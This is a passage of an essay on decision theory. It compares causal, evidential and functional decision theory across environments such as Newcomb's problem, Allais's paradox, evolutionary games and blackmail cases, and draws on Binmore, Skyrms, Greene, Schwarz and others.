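Most people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. But bets 3 and 4 are bets 1 and 2 with the same $100 added on white, so the sure-thing principle requires anyone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 to prefer bet 3 to bet 4. No assignment of probabilities fits the popular choices either, because preferring bet 1 means treating red as more likely than black, and preferring bet 4 means the opposite.

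Savage accepted the principle and everything that follows from it, but only for what he called a *small world*, in which the agent can consider in advance every piece of information she might ever receive. He thought it "preposterous" to use his theory anywhere else.

Binmore explains the restriction with a story about where probabilities come from. An agent called Alice imagines each course events might take and asks what odds her gut feelings would then suggest. Her answers conflict, so she adjusts them until they are consistent. They then all follow from a single set of initial probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Using the rule only saves her from having to remember what she decided about each case.

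In a large world Alice can't do this. Something may happen that was not on her list of possibilities, and she will have to revise the list. Savage's axioms give her no reason to keep the opinions she formed using the old one. Binmore remarks that nobody would say Isaac Newton should have allowed for the possibility that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add up. Consistency is also not always worth the sacrifice. Physicists keep using both quantum theory and relativity, which conflict where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain.

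Binmore makes this point by comparing Savage's theory to Euclid's geometry. Greek geometers who measured triangles in a field would have found that the angles added up to very nearly 180 degrees. They would have gone wrong only by assuming the same of triangles the size of a continent. Binmore calls economists flat-earthers if they apply Savage's theory everywhere. He keeps the theory for small worlds and asks for a classification of large ones, so that theorists can tailor new decision theories to them.

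He also proposes one such theory, for an agent who has just been surprised. She knows that a ball drawn from the urn has a 1/3 probability of being red and a 2/3 probability of not being red. Anywhere from none to all of the remaining balls could be white, so she gives white a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. For "red or white", the lower probability is 1/3 and the upper is 1. In one version of the proposal, she evaluates a bet using a weighted average of the lower and upper probabilities. If the lower one gets more than half the weight, white and black each count for less than 1/3, and "red or white" counts for less than 2/3. She then prefers bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3, as most people do.

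Some experimental evidence supports drawing the boundary where Binmore does. He reports that the popular pattern becomes much weaker when experimenters present the urn as a small world, above all by removing suspicion that they are rigging the draw. Even then, Savage's theory predicts reasonably well only for subjects who pass some further test of rationality.

Binmore's environments, however, differ in how much an agent can foresee, and that is not what divides EDT from CDT. The two theories disagree about both the prisoner's dilemma against a copy and Newcomb's problem, which are small worlds. The first is a game, and Binmore exempts game theory from his criticism because a game counts as a small world almost by definition. In the second, the agent knows everything that might be in the two boxes.

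A defender of the environment-relative view can still use Binmore's method, which is to review the assumptions behind a set of axioms when extending it. Gibbard's added condition makes one of Savage's assumptions explicit, namely that the states do not depend on the act. Predictors and copies call that assumption into question, because the agent can't influence what they have done but can't treat it as unrelated to her choice either.

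### How wealth grows

Kendiukhov's *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), subtitled *The Fifth Fourth Postulate of Decision Theory*, makes the comparison with Euclid for a related axiom, *independence*. This axiom is part of the system of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who worked with known probabilities, whereas Savage worked with states. It requires that if an agent prefers gamble X to gamble Y, she also prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z", whatever Z is.

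In a well-known puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, people violate the independence axiom. X is a million euros for certain, and Y is a 10/11 chance of five million. The agent has an 11% chance of getting her choice of X or Y, and an 89% chance of getting Z.

- If Z is a million, she is choosing between a certain million and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the certain million, which is the X side.
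- If Z is nothing, she is choosing between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Most people go for the five million, which is the Y side.

This violates independence, since only Z has changed. Kendiukhov considers the popular choices rational because an agent faces the whole gamble at once, and Z is part of it.

The best argument for the independence axiom is a result Peter Hammond published in 1988. It relies on two properties. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if she carries out her plans, and a *consequentialist*, in the decision theorist's sense, if her choice at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. Suppose a draw determines whether she gets Z or chooses between X and Y. If she gets to choose, Z is no longer possible, so a consequentialist makes the same choice whatever Z was. If she is also dynamically consistent, her plan before the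 draw matched that choice, so the plan cannot have depended on Z either, which is what independence requires.

An agent who violates the axiom while remaining a consequentialist is open to a *money pump*. Suppose that Z is getting nothing, and that she prefers Y to X before the draw but would prefer X to Y once Z was ruled out. She starts with X as her prize and pays a small fee to exchange it for Y. If the draw rules out Z, she pays another fee to change back, so she ends up with the prize she started with, minus two fees.

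Kendiukhov accepts the proof and points out that it needs both properties. An agent can violate independence safely if she keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice*. The agent picks the best plan for the whole sequence and carries it out, even at points where she would otherwise do something else. The essay at first said that *sophisticated choice*, in which the agent predicts what she will later want and plans around it, was also safe. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment that such an agent can end up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew the whole problem in advance, and that this is the usual definition of a money pump. Kendiukhov agreed and added a note, so the argument now depends on resolute choice.

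Thornley also objects to that, and credits the objection to Gustafsson. When the time comes to carry out the plan, a resolute agent either acts against her preferences or has changed them, and if she has changed them, she is no longer defending her original preferences. Kendiukhov replies that this does not apply to an agent whose preferences are about the whole course of her wealth, because those preferences never change.

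That reply draws on *ergodicity economics*, a programme associated with Ole Peters, in which the way wealth grows determines how to evaluate a gamble. A bet from the comments shows why someone might think so. A player repeatedly stakes everything she has on a fair coin toss. Heads increases her wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%.

mean factor per round = ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

long-run factor per round = √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

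Players' average wealth grows 5% a round. But over many rounds heads and tails come up about equally often, and each head-tail pair multiplies a player's wealth by 0.9. After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 have about $13,150 on average, while the median player has 52 cents. About one in seven players gets the 56 or more heads needed to come out ahead, and a few enormous fortunes account for the high average.

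So a player who must stake everything should stay out. If she can choose how much to stake, she maximizes the long-run factor by betting a quarter of her wealth each time. Heads then multiplies her wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, so the long-run factor is √1.0125, or about 1.006.

In a different environment, each round adds $50 or subtracts $40, however rich the player is, so gains no longer compound. Over many rounds, her average winnings per round approach the mean of $5. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, an agent should therefore maximise expected wealth when wealth grows by addition and the expected logarithm of wealth when it grows by multiplication. The criterion depends on the environment, as the sum of a triangle's angles depends on the curvature of the surface.

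Some commenters replied that expected utility theory already handles both cases. An agent whose utility is always the logarithm of her wealth turns down the repeated bet of everything she has, because ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 is negative. She accepts a single bet of plus $50 or minus $40 if (W + 50)(W − 40) is greater than W², where W is her wealth, which is true when W is more than $200. The richer she is, the closer she comes to judging bets of fixed sums by their mean alone. She keeps the same utility function and never violates independence, even as her behaviour changes with her circumstances.

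Kendiukhov answers that the two agents still differ. Someone with $100 in the additive environment should take the bet under the growth criterion, but the logarithmic agent refuses it. One commenter thought the logarithmic agent was right to refuse, since betting large sums without regard to risk can lead to ruin. Three losses in a row would cost the player $120, which is more than she has. Another commenter pointed out that the growth criterion has trouble comparing a gamble of one kind with a gamble of the other. Kendiukhov would apply a different transformation to each, but one result is then in dollars per round and the other is a percentage, so the agent needs a further rule to compare them. Any view that gives each environment its own criterion has this difficulty when a choice spans two environments.

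The arithmetic of the bet shows that the best way to bet depends on how wealth grows, but not that the standard of rational choice does, because a single agent with logarithmic utility can adapt to both settings. Kendiukhov's sequel, *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* (2026), is more cautious. It treats the growth criterion as a family of rules, one for each environment, and accepts that within any fixed environment the rule coincides with maximising expected utility.

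Neither essay's case against independence tells an agent how many boxes to take. Kendiukhov said as much under the first, which is about how to score a probability distribution over outcomes. CDT, EDT and FDT disagree about which distribution belongs to each act. The sequel separates the two questions with a calculation. It scores Newcomb's problem with a very cautious rule due to the philosopher Lara Buchak, under which an agent starts from the worst outcome and multiplies any possible improvement by the square of its probability. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, an agent who supposes as FDT directs gets:

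One box: 0.99² × 1,000,000 = 980,100

Both boxes: 1,000 + 0.01² × 1,000,000 = 1,100

She takes one box. An agent who uses the same cautious rule but supposes as CDT directs takes both, because taking both still dominates. If the first agent were cautious enough, she would take both boxes too, so the choice also depends on how an agent scores outcomes. But learning how wealth grows can't settle the dispute between the two agents.

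### Who meets whom

The philosopher Brian Skyrms found a setting in which facts about a population determine whether the evidential weights are right. *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1994) argues that biologists need the formula from *The Logic of Decision*, the book in which Richard Jeffrey set out what is now called EDT. *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (Skyrms, 2002) gives a short tutorial with worked cases.

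Picture a large population of animals that meet in pairs. Each animal has a fixed strategy, and the payoffs are in *fitness*, which is roughly the expected number of offspring. If pairs form at random, an animal's own strategy makes no difference to whom it meets:

fitness of B = sum over all strategies A of pr(A) × (payoff to B against A)

The weights are the same for every B. Savage's theory calculates expected utility in this way, and so does CDT when the agent cannot influence the states. But animals often meet their own kind, because relatives live close together or because cooperators recognise one another. The weights then have to be conditional on the strategy:

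fitness of B = sum over all strategies A of pr(A | B) × (payoff to B against A)

This is Jeffrey's formula. Skyrms sums up the two results as slogans: random pairing goes with Savage and correlation with Jeffrey.

His first example comes from the biologist W. D. Hamilton and has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Partner defects | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 2 | 4 |
| Cooperate | 1 | 3 |

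Suppose cooperation is a rare trait that an animal shows if it inherits one copy of a certain gene from either parent. If animals pair at random, nearly every partner is a defector, so cooperators have a fitness of 1 and defectors have a fitness of 2, and the trait dies out.

If every animal plays with a sibling, a cooperator's sibling has inherited the cooperation gene from the same parent half the time. A defector's sibling almost always defects, because the gene is rare.

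Fitness of cooperating: ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Fitness of defecting: 1 × 2 = 2

The two strategies do equally well. If cooperators met one another more than half the time, cooperation would spread, even though defecting yields one unit more against either kind of partner. The 1994 paper proves more generally that natural selection can favour a strictly dominated strategy when encounters are correlated.

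The choice of formula matters in practice. In a 1971 paper Hamilton suggested a shortcut for games between relatives, which adds to each payoff the partner's payoff multiplied by their degree of relatedness. In the sibling example this also gives a tie. But suppose that clones play each other and that the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 7 instead of 4. Under the shortcut, cooperating is better when most others defect (8 against 4), and defecting is better when most others cooperate (8 against 6), so the population should end up mixed. But clones only meet their own type, so cooperators always get 3 and defectors always get 2, which are the figures Jeffrey's formula gives directly.

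It also yields *Hamilton's rule*, the best-known result about the evolution of altruism. Suppose that cooperating costs an animal a fixed amount and gives its partner a fixed benefit. Then:

fitness of cooperating = base − cost + pr(C | C) × benefit

fitness of defecting = base + pr(C | D) × benefit

Here pr(C | C) is the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and pr(C | D) is the chance that a defector's partner does. If R stands for the difference between them, cooperation has the higher fitness when

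R × benefit > cost

In the sibling example the cost is 1, the benefit is 2 and R is ½, which gives the tie again.

Hamilton's rule also covers Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. In both, the base is $1,000, the cost of cooperating (or of leaving the second box) is $1,000, and the benefit is $1,000,000. If the two sides match with probability p, then R is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The rule is satisfied when (2p − 1) × 1,000,000 > 1,000, or p > 0.5005, which is also EDT's break-even point.

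This example is the closest to the geometers' measurements. A biologist can find R by counting who meets whom, just as a surveyor can find curvature by adding up the angles of a triangle. R can differ between populations, and the simpler formula is correct where R is zero.

Skyrms's formula calculates the fitness of a strategy. In evolutionary game theory, he writes, "the real players are the strategies", because strategies persist while individuals do not. None of his animals chooses anything. If one of them could deliberate, it would still find that it gets one unit more by defecting, whatever its sibling does. A defender of CDT can therefore accept every number in both papers and still recommend that it defect. FDT might well agree with CDT here. The siblings resemble each other because they share a parent, which makes the gene a common cause, like the lesion in the smoking problem, unless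 the gene works by giving both siblings the same way of deciding.

A second reservation is that a biologist can use Jeffrey's formula for every population. When pairs form at random, pr(A | B) equals pr(A), and Jeffrey's formula reduces to Savage's. Savage's formula is therefore a special case of Jeffrey's here, much as flat space is a special case of Riemann's scheme, whereas hyperbolic and Euclidean geometry contradict each other.

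### Assembling the full view

Binmore wants the choice of axioms to depend on what an agent can foresee. Kendiukhov, in the first essay, scores gambles according to how wealth grows, and Skyrms chooses a formula for fitness according to the pattern of encounters. None of the three claims that CDT, EDT and FDT are each right for some environments.

*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* comes closer. In it, Kendiukhov describes a decision theory as a bundle of answers to three questions: how to score a gamble, what to suppose when considering an act, and how choices at different times should fit together. CDT, EDT and FDT are three answers to the second question. He reports that he first looked for bundles that are coherent everywhere but found none. He now aims to record which bundles meet which demands, in which class of environments, under what assumptions and with what drawbacks.

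This makes a theory's merits depend on both the environment and the demands, such as not paying for what one could have had free or not overturning one's own plans. A theory that meets these demands in some class of environments is coherent there, but Kendiukhov does not say that it is correct there.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a forum essay, denies that there is a fact about whether CDT or EDT is better. It traces the disagreement to an ambiguity in the question. Suppose a miracle overrode an agent's programming at the moment of choice, too late for the predictor to have foreseen it. Taking both boxes would then yield more, so CDT wins. But if we ask which actual agents end up richer, the answer is those who take one box, so EDT wins. The essay lists eight such readings, some of them about which agents a programmer should build, and compares the debate to an argument over the best programming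 language.

The essay makes the right decision theory depend on the question being asked, which resembles what happened to the parallel postulate in pure mathematics more than what happened to it in physics. Once someone specifies which lines they mean, nothing is left to dispute. Likewise, the essay holds that once a person has said precisely what they want from a decision theory, the answer follows. The environment-relative view requires that the answer still depend partly on the world even then.

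A defender of matching decision theories to environments can judge each theory by how well its followers do, on average, in a given environment. Their results depend on how strongly the agent's choice correlates with things she cares about and on what produces the correlation. CDT does worse than the other two theories when the correlation comes from copies of the agent or from predictors that model her, EDT does worse when it comes from a common cause, and otherwise all three do equally well. An agent can investigate both the strength of the correlation and its source, for instance by checking a predictor's record and finding out how it makes its forecasts.

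FDT wins each time, which is a problem for the claim that no theory is right everywhere. Defenders of that claim need stranger cases to find an environment where FDT loses. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* mentions demons that punish agents for applying a particular theory, and one can imagine such a demon for any theory. By this standard, no theory can be best in every environment, though people will disagree about how much such environments should count.

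The third premise has a more serious gap. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can agree about the predictor's accuracy, its methods and the average winnings of everyone who has ever played, and still disagree about how many boxes to take. In geometry, if Lobachevsky's followers and Euclid's had agreed on every angle and distance, under a shared convention about rods and light rays, they would have had to agree about the shape of space too. To get from facts about an environment to a decision theory, the defender needs the further premise that the right theory for an environment is the one whose followers do best there. Measurement can't establish that premise, and two-boxers reject it.

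## The case for one theory that takes the environment as an input

A surveyor who knows Riemann's geometry can use the same theory in a field and on an ocean, because curvature is a quantity inside the theory. Some decision theorists want to treat predictors and copies similarly, as inputs to a single theory. An agent would use that theory everywhere and give it a description of her environment, and its advice would change only because the description had changed.

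CDT and EDT already take the environment as an input, up to a point. A CDT agent starts from a diagram of what causes what, and an EDT agent from a set of probabilities. Each does badly in some environments. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is because an EDT agent takes into account every correlation between its act and the rest of the world, including accidental ones, whereas a CDT agent takes into account only the correlations that its act causes. They designed FDT to keep the right correlations in every environment.

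### One rule, several diagrams

In these diagrams, an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. To evaluate an option, the agent sets one variable and recalculates only what lies downstream of it. The umbrella example looks like this:

procedure → act → outcome ← rain

In the diagram, a CDT agent sets the "act" node and an FDT agent sets the "procedure" node. The procedure's only arrow leads to the act, so setting the procedure to "take the umbrella" also sets the act to "take the umbrella", and the two agents then do the same calculation. FDT therefore gives the same answer as CDT in any diagram where the procedure's only arrow leads to the act.

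That includes the smoking lesion problem, where EDT goes wrong. A lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless:

cancer ← lesion → act ← procedure

The cancer does not depend on the agent's decision procedure, so an FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a poor example, because the agent has to be uncertain about what she wants. They prefer a case in which she can know herself perfectly. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to ask for $1,000, but only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse.

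An EDT agent who has the letter pays, because paying would be proof that the house is sound. But whether the house has termites does not depend on her act or her procedure. If the chance of termites is t, homeowners who would pay lose 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t) on average, compared with 1,000,000t for those who would refuse. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

In Newcomb's problem, the procedure has a second arrow:

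procedure → act → money

procedure → forecast → opaque box → money

In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box depend on the agent's decision procedure but not on its act, so functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking one box and causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the copy's act likewise depends on the procedure they share but not on the agent's act.

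Dependence on the procedure comes in degrees. Let d be the amount by which the probability of a full box rises if the procedure returns "one box" instead of "both boxes". FDT recommends taking one box when

d × 1,000,000 > 1,000

or when d is greater than 0.001. If a predictor is 99% accurate because she models the agent's procedure, d is 0.98. If she is equally accurate because of some trait that merely accompanies one-boxing, d is 0. This quantity is the closest thing in FDT to curvature, since it belongs to the environment and changes the answer while the rule stays the same.

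### When the agent can already see the money

In the cases so far, FDT only matches whichever of the older theories does better, but Yudkowsky and Soares also describe cases in which it beats both. In one, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will take only that box. Once the agent can see the million, leaving the thousand behind is no longer evidence of anything good, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so followers of either theory usually find the large box empty.

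An FDT agent takes only the large box even when she can see that it is full. Her observation changes which variable she sets, from the procedure's output in general to its output on seeing a full box, but she still considers the possibilities that the observation rules out. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent would take both boxes if the large one were empty.

One box on seeing it full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

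Both boxes on seeing it full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Both sums include outcomes in which the box is empty, although she is looking at a full one.

That seems strange to many people, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take him to town only if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once he is safe, neither CDT nor EDT gives him a reason to pay, so she leaves followers of both theories to die. People who would take both visible boxes often think he should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that intuitions deserve little trust when they depend so much on how the problem is told.

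A blackmail case shows how the advice of functional decision theory (FDT) varies with the environment. A blackmailer demands $1,000 to keep a secret that would cost the victim $1,000,000 if released. Releasing it would hurt the blackmailer too, so she makes the threat only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Someone who would pay always gets the threat and loses $1,000. Someone who would refuse gets it only by mistake, with probability e, and loses $1,000,000 × e on average. FDT therefore recommends refusing if the blackmailer errs less than once in a thousand cases, and paying if she errs more often. Below that rate, an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the threat, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that the secret will come out.

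### Judging theories by their results

One-boxers defend their choice in Newcomb's problem by pointing out that they end up richer than two-boxers. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks this argument does not vindicate EDT, because EDT's success doesn't generalise. When the boxes are transparent, EDT agents end up as poor as CDT agents. He proposes looking for a theory that makes its followers rich whether the boxes are opaque or transparent, and that also does well in other environments.

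Greene compares decision theorists to pharmacologists, who justify a drug by its effects rather than by deriving it from axioms. He takes this attitude from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to choose heads or tails and offered a prize if a partner in another room chose the same one. A player who follows standard game theory chooses at random and wins half the time. Most people choose heads and do much better, so Schelling counted their rule as rational whatever its justification.

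Decision theorists can run such tests as thought experiments, but they have to decide what to vary. If they vary the act and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxing does better, but if, before the predictor examines anyone, they vary the theory that agents follow, one-boxing theories do better. Greene attributes the dispute over Newcomb's problem to this choice rather than to rival definitions of expected utility. He favours varying theories because he finds it odd that being rational should make an agent do worse once the experiment has removed differences in ability, belief and luck. In the smoking lesion problem, neither the act nor the theory affects the lesion, so both experiments favour smoking.

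Several theories fail Greene's tests. McClennen's resolute choosers stick to their plans, but someone who first hears of the predictor when the boxes are in front of her has made no plan, so she takes both. The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids this by having agents follow the plan they would have chosen before they had any evidence. To get the smoking lesion problem right, such an agent must evaluate plans by what they cause. But a plan to take one box causes a full box only if the predictor has not yet made the forecast. With a nearly perfect predictor, the plan is worthwhile if the chance that the forecast is still to come is above about 0.001, and Greene sees no good way for an agent without evidence to estimate that chance. He thinks FDT might solve the problem, because it does not focus on causes and times, but he leaves the question to further tests.

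His approach only partly supports the single-theory view. He suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment, even after excluding experiments that reward or punish agents for the theory they hold. But he applies the same test to every problem, on which the rational act is the one recommended by a theory that does best in that problem. This is close to the environment-relative view, with a fixed method for matching theories to environments.

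Greene also excludes some problems that FDT covers. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the agent's theory cannot have influenced it, and an experiment would test whatever produced the agent. Greene doesn't discuss copies, but his restriction seems to exclude many problems that involve them, since adopting a theory does not cause a twin in another room to adopt it.

### How close CDT can come

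In some environments CDT can accept the same policies as a theory like FDT, provided the agent has suitable beliefs about where she is. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT), a close relative of FDT, selects the policy that looked best before the agent observed anything. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) proves the claim in its title. "Memoryless" means that the agent acts only on what she currently observes. "Cartesian" means that she is separate from the environment and affects it only through her acts. SIA is the *self-indication assumption*, which in this setting means that an agent who doesn't know which of several situations she is in weights each one by how often she expects to be in it.

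A small example shows why the result holds. A driver will come to two junctions that look the same, and at each one she cannot remember whether she has already passed the other. Turning off at the first is worth 1, turning off at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If she drives on with probability p at each junction, the value of her policy is

V = (1 − p) × 1 + p(1 − p) × 0 + p² × 2 = 1 − p + 2p²

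The best policy is always to drive on, which is worth 2.

Now suppose she is at a junction and reasons as a CDT agent, who treats what she does here as having no effect on how she would choose at the other junction. She always reaches the first junction and reaches the second with probability p, so SIA gives them weights in the ratio 1 to p. At the first, driving on gains 2p − 1 compared with turning off, because she will then drive past the second with probability p. At the second, driving on gains 2. The weighted total is

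1 × (2p − 1) + p × 2 = 4p − 1

This is the rate at which V increases with p. So if no small change in p would improve the policy, a CDT agent has no reason to depart from it. At p = 1 the total is 3, so she drives on.

CDT with SIA accepts the best policy, but it also accepts worse ones. A driver who always turns off has p = 0 and a total of −1, so she wants to keep turning off, although her policy is worth only 1. At p = ¼ the total is zero, so a driver with that policy has no objection to it either, although its value of 0.875 is the lowest available. CDT with SIA therefore cannot pick out the best policy, whereas UDT can because it compares whole policies.

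The same reasoning can apply to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor makes her forecast by running a simulation so detailed that the agent cannot tell whether she is inside it. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. If she is not, it costs $1,000. Giving the two possibilities equal weight, she finds that one-boxing gains

½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500

So a CDT agent who cares what the real person receives takes one box. She is using the same theory as before with a different description of her environment. But a predictor might instead work out the output of the agent's procedure by studying it, without running anything the agent could mistake for herself. There would then be no second situation for SIA to weight, and a CDT agent would take both boxes again.

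### An agent that switches at 0.55

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) programmed an agent whose choice in Newcomb's problem varies with the predictor's accuracy. In reinforcement learning, software learns from rewards, usually on the assumption that the environment responds to its actions and not to its policy. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a framework for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider a set of models without assigning them probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst case.

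The payoffs in their version were small:

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 | 1 |

The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box, and the predictor has access to p. With accuracy a, she forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a). A perfect predictor therefore forecasts it exactly as often as the agent does it, and one with an accuracy of 0.5 is only guessing. The average reward is

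10 × [p(2a − 1) + (1 − a)] + (1 − p)

The expected payoff increases with p, the probability of taking one box, when 10(2a − 1) is greater than 1, that is, when the predictor's accuracy a is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took both boxes below that accuracy and one box above it. The break-even point is higher than the standard problem's 0.5005 because the large prize is only ten times the small one.

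Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoff table, the predictor's accuracy and how her forecast depends on the policy. This left it nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against, so the infra-Bayesian part of the design seems to have made no difference. They claim in their abstract that the agent outperforms classical decision theories in this problem, but they report no runs of a CDT or EDT agent, and they acknowledge that EDT also takes one box. The experiment does show one rule changing its recommendation at the right point when a number describing the environment changes, but it gives no evidence that the agent could discover a predictor for itself.

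The worst-case rule did matter in another of their tests, and it suited some environments better than others. The agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also occasionally cost the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but an ordinary Bayesian agent started out believing that only 1% were, its median shortfall from the best policy in risky worlds was about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew it, its median shortfall was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

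### What depends on the procedure?

The programmers hand-coded the link between policy and forecast into their agent. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise assume that an FDT agent already has the right diagram. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that they never explain how to work out what would follow if the decision procedure gave a different output. He had refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions.

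If FDT in fact returns "one box", supposing that it returns "both boxes" means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, but there they accept whatever follows, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT returned "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Schwarz also asks whether an agent who imagines FDT giving a different answer to one problem can hold its answers to other problems fixed. If she can't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

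MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, calls FDT deeply indeterminate. One difficulty is the lack of a precise test for whether two physical systems are running the same procedure, or similar enough ones. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain dependence in terms of multiple implementations of the same mathematical function. That account settles the case of an exact copy, but not the case of a predictor who uses a simplified model that leaves out half of the agent's reasoning and is still right 99% of the time. Her record is compatible with any d from 0 to 0.98, and FDT's advice changes at 0.001.

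Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may be necessarily true. An FDT agent needs to answer only a narrow kind of question, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if her procedure gave a different output. People already do something similar when they take into account that someone is predicting them. The history of CDT also supports their case, since philosophers were using it in the 1970s, decades before Pearl explained how to infer a causal diagram from data.

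But experimenters could test causal claims long before Pearl, by changing one thing and seeing whether another changed. They can't test a procedure's output this way, because a procedure that returned a different output for the same input would be a different procedure. Greene's experiment, a partial substitute, would give different theories to many agents, let the predictor examine them, and compare her forecasts across the groups. The difference would be an ordinary causal effect that could serve as a measure of d. The experiment would not measure d for existing copies, or for forecasts made before the agents had their theories.

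FDT does not define dependence on a procedure as precisely as Gauss defined curvature. It gives definite advice where everyone would draw the same diagram, as with an exact copy, a perfect simulation or a world where nothing models the agent. It is still incomplete for the many cases in between, so it is not yet the general theory its defenders want.

### Acts that look plainly harmful

A precise definition would not satisfy critics who think that FDT recommends bad choices even when the diagram is clear. Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain that nothing like this will happen again. If the blackmailer is reliable enough at predicting who will pay, then under FDT the victim should refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, because the victim is already facing blackmail and cannot choose to avoid it. MacAskill objects that FDT violates a basic principle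 he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. An FDT agent also violates it by leaving $1,000 in plain sight in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

FDT's defenders reply that agents who refuse to pay rarely face blackmail. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that if the blackmailer never errs, a refuser can't face ruin, so that situation cannot count against FDT. Schwarz answers that his blackmailer is fallible, so some FDT agents are ruined. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he thinks a better test is which theory gets better results in each decision problem, however the problem came about, though he admits he can't prove this.

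Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar charge against CDT. In a case they discuss, Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in tomorrow, and he will go there. His predictions are perfect unless she chooses by tossing a truly random coin. Someone offers to sell her such a coin for $1, which would give her a 50% chance of surviving. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice. If she thinks he is more likely to be in one city, she calculates that going to the other gives her a better than even chance of surviving, so she declines the coin and dies. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists deny that CDT gets cases like this wrong.

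Schwarz's strangest case against FDT involves a man deciding whether to have children. He is sure that children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents here have much worse lives than CDT agents. That is true among men who already exist, but the comparison depends on whom we count, since a CDT agent whose father also followed CDT would probably never have been born.

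Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except what she does, or would do, in the problem. Schwarz replies that this assumes FDT's own understanding of "depends". A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they lack a formal definition of fairness.

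Schwarz also suggests adapting an agent to her environment by changing what she wants. Two copies who follow CDT will both stay silent if each cares as much about the other's prison sentence as about her own. A CDT agent who is so proud that he would rather be ruined than give in to blackmail will refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise.

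## The case that one theory is correct whatever the environment rewards

Schwarz grants that selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following FDT, but this doesn't persuade him that its advice is right. Many philosophers likewise think the standard of rational choice is the same in every environment, though they disagree about what it is. David Lewis thought CDT was correct, whereas Arif Ahmed defends EDT. Defenders of CDT admit that its followers end up poor where predictors reward one-boxing, but they don't think this makes the theory wrong there.

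### Agreement about the money

Followers of CDT and followers of EDT expect the same results in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, both expect one-boxers to average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, and both accept that every one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind. Seeing the payouts therefore gives neither side evidence against its theory.

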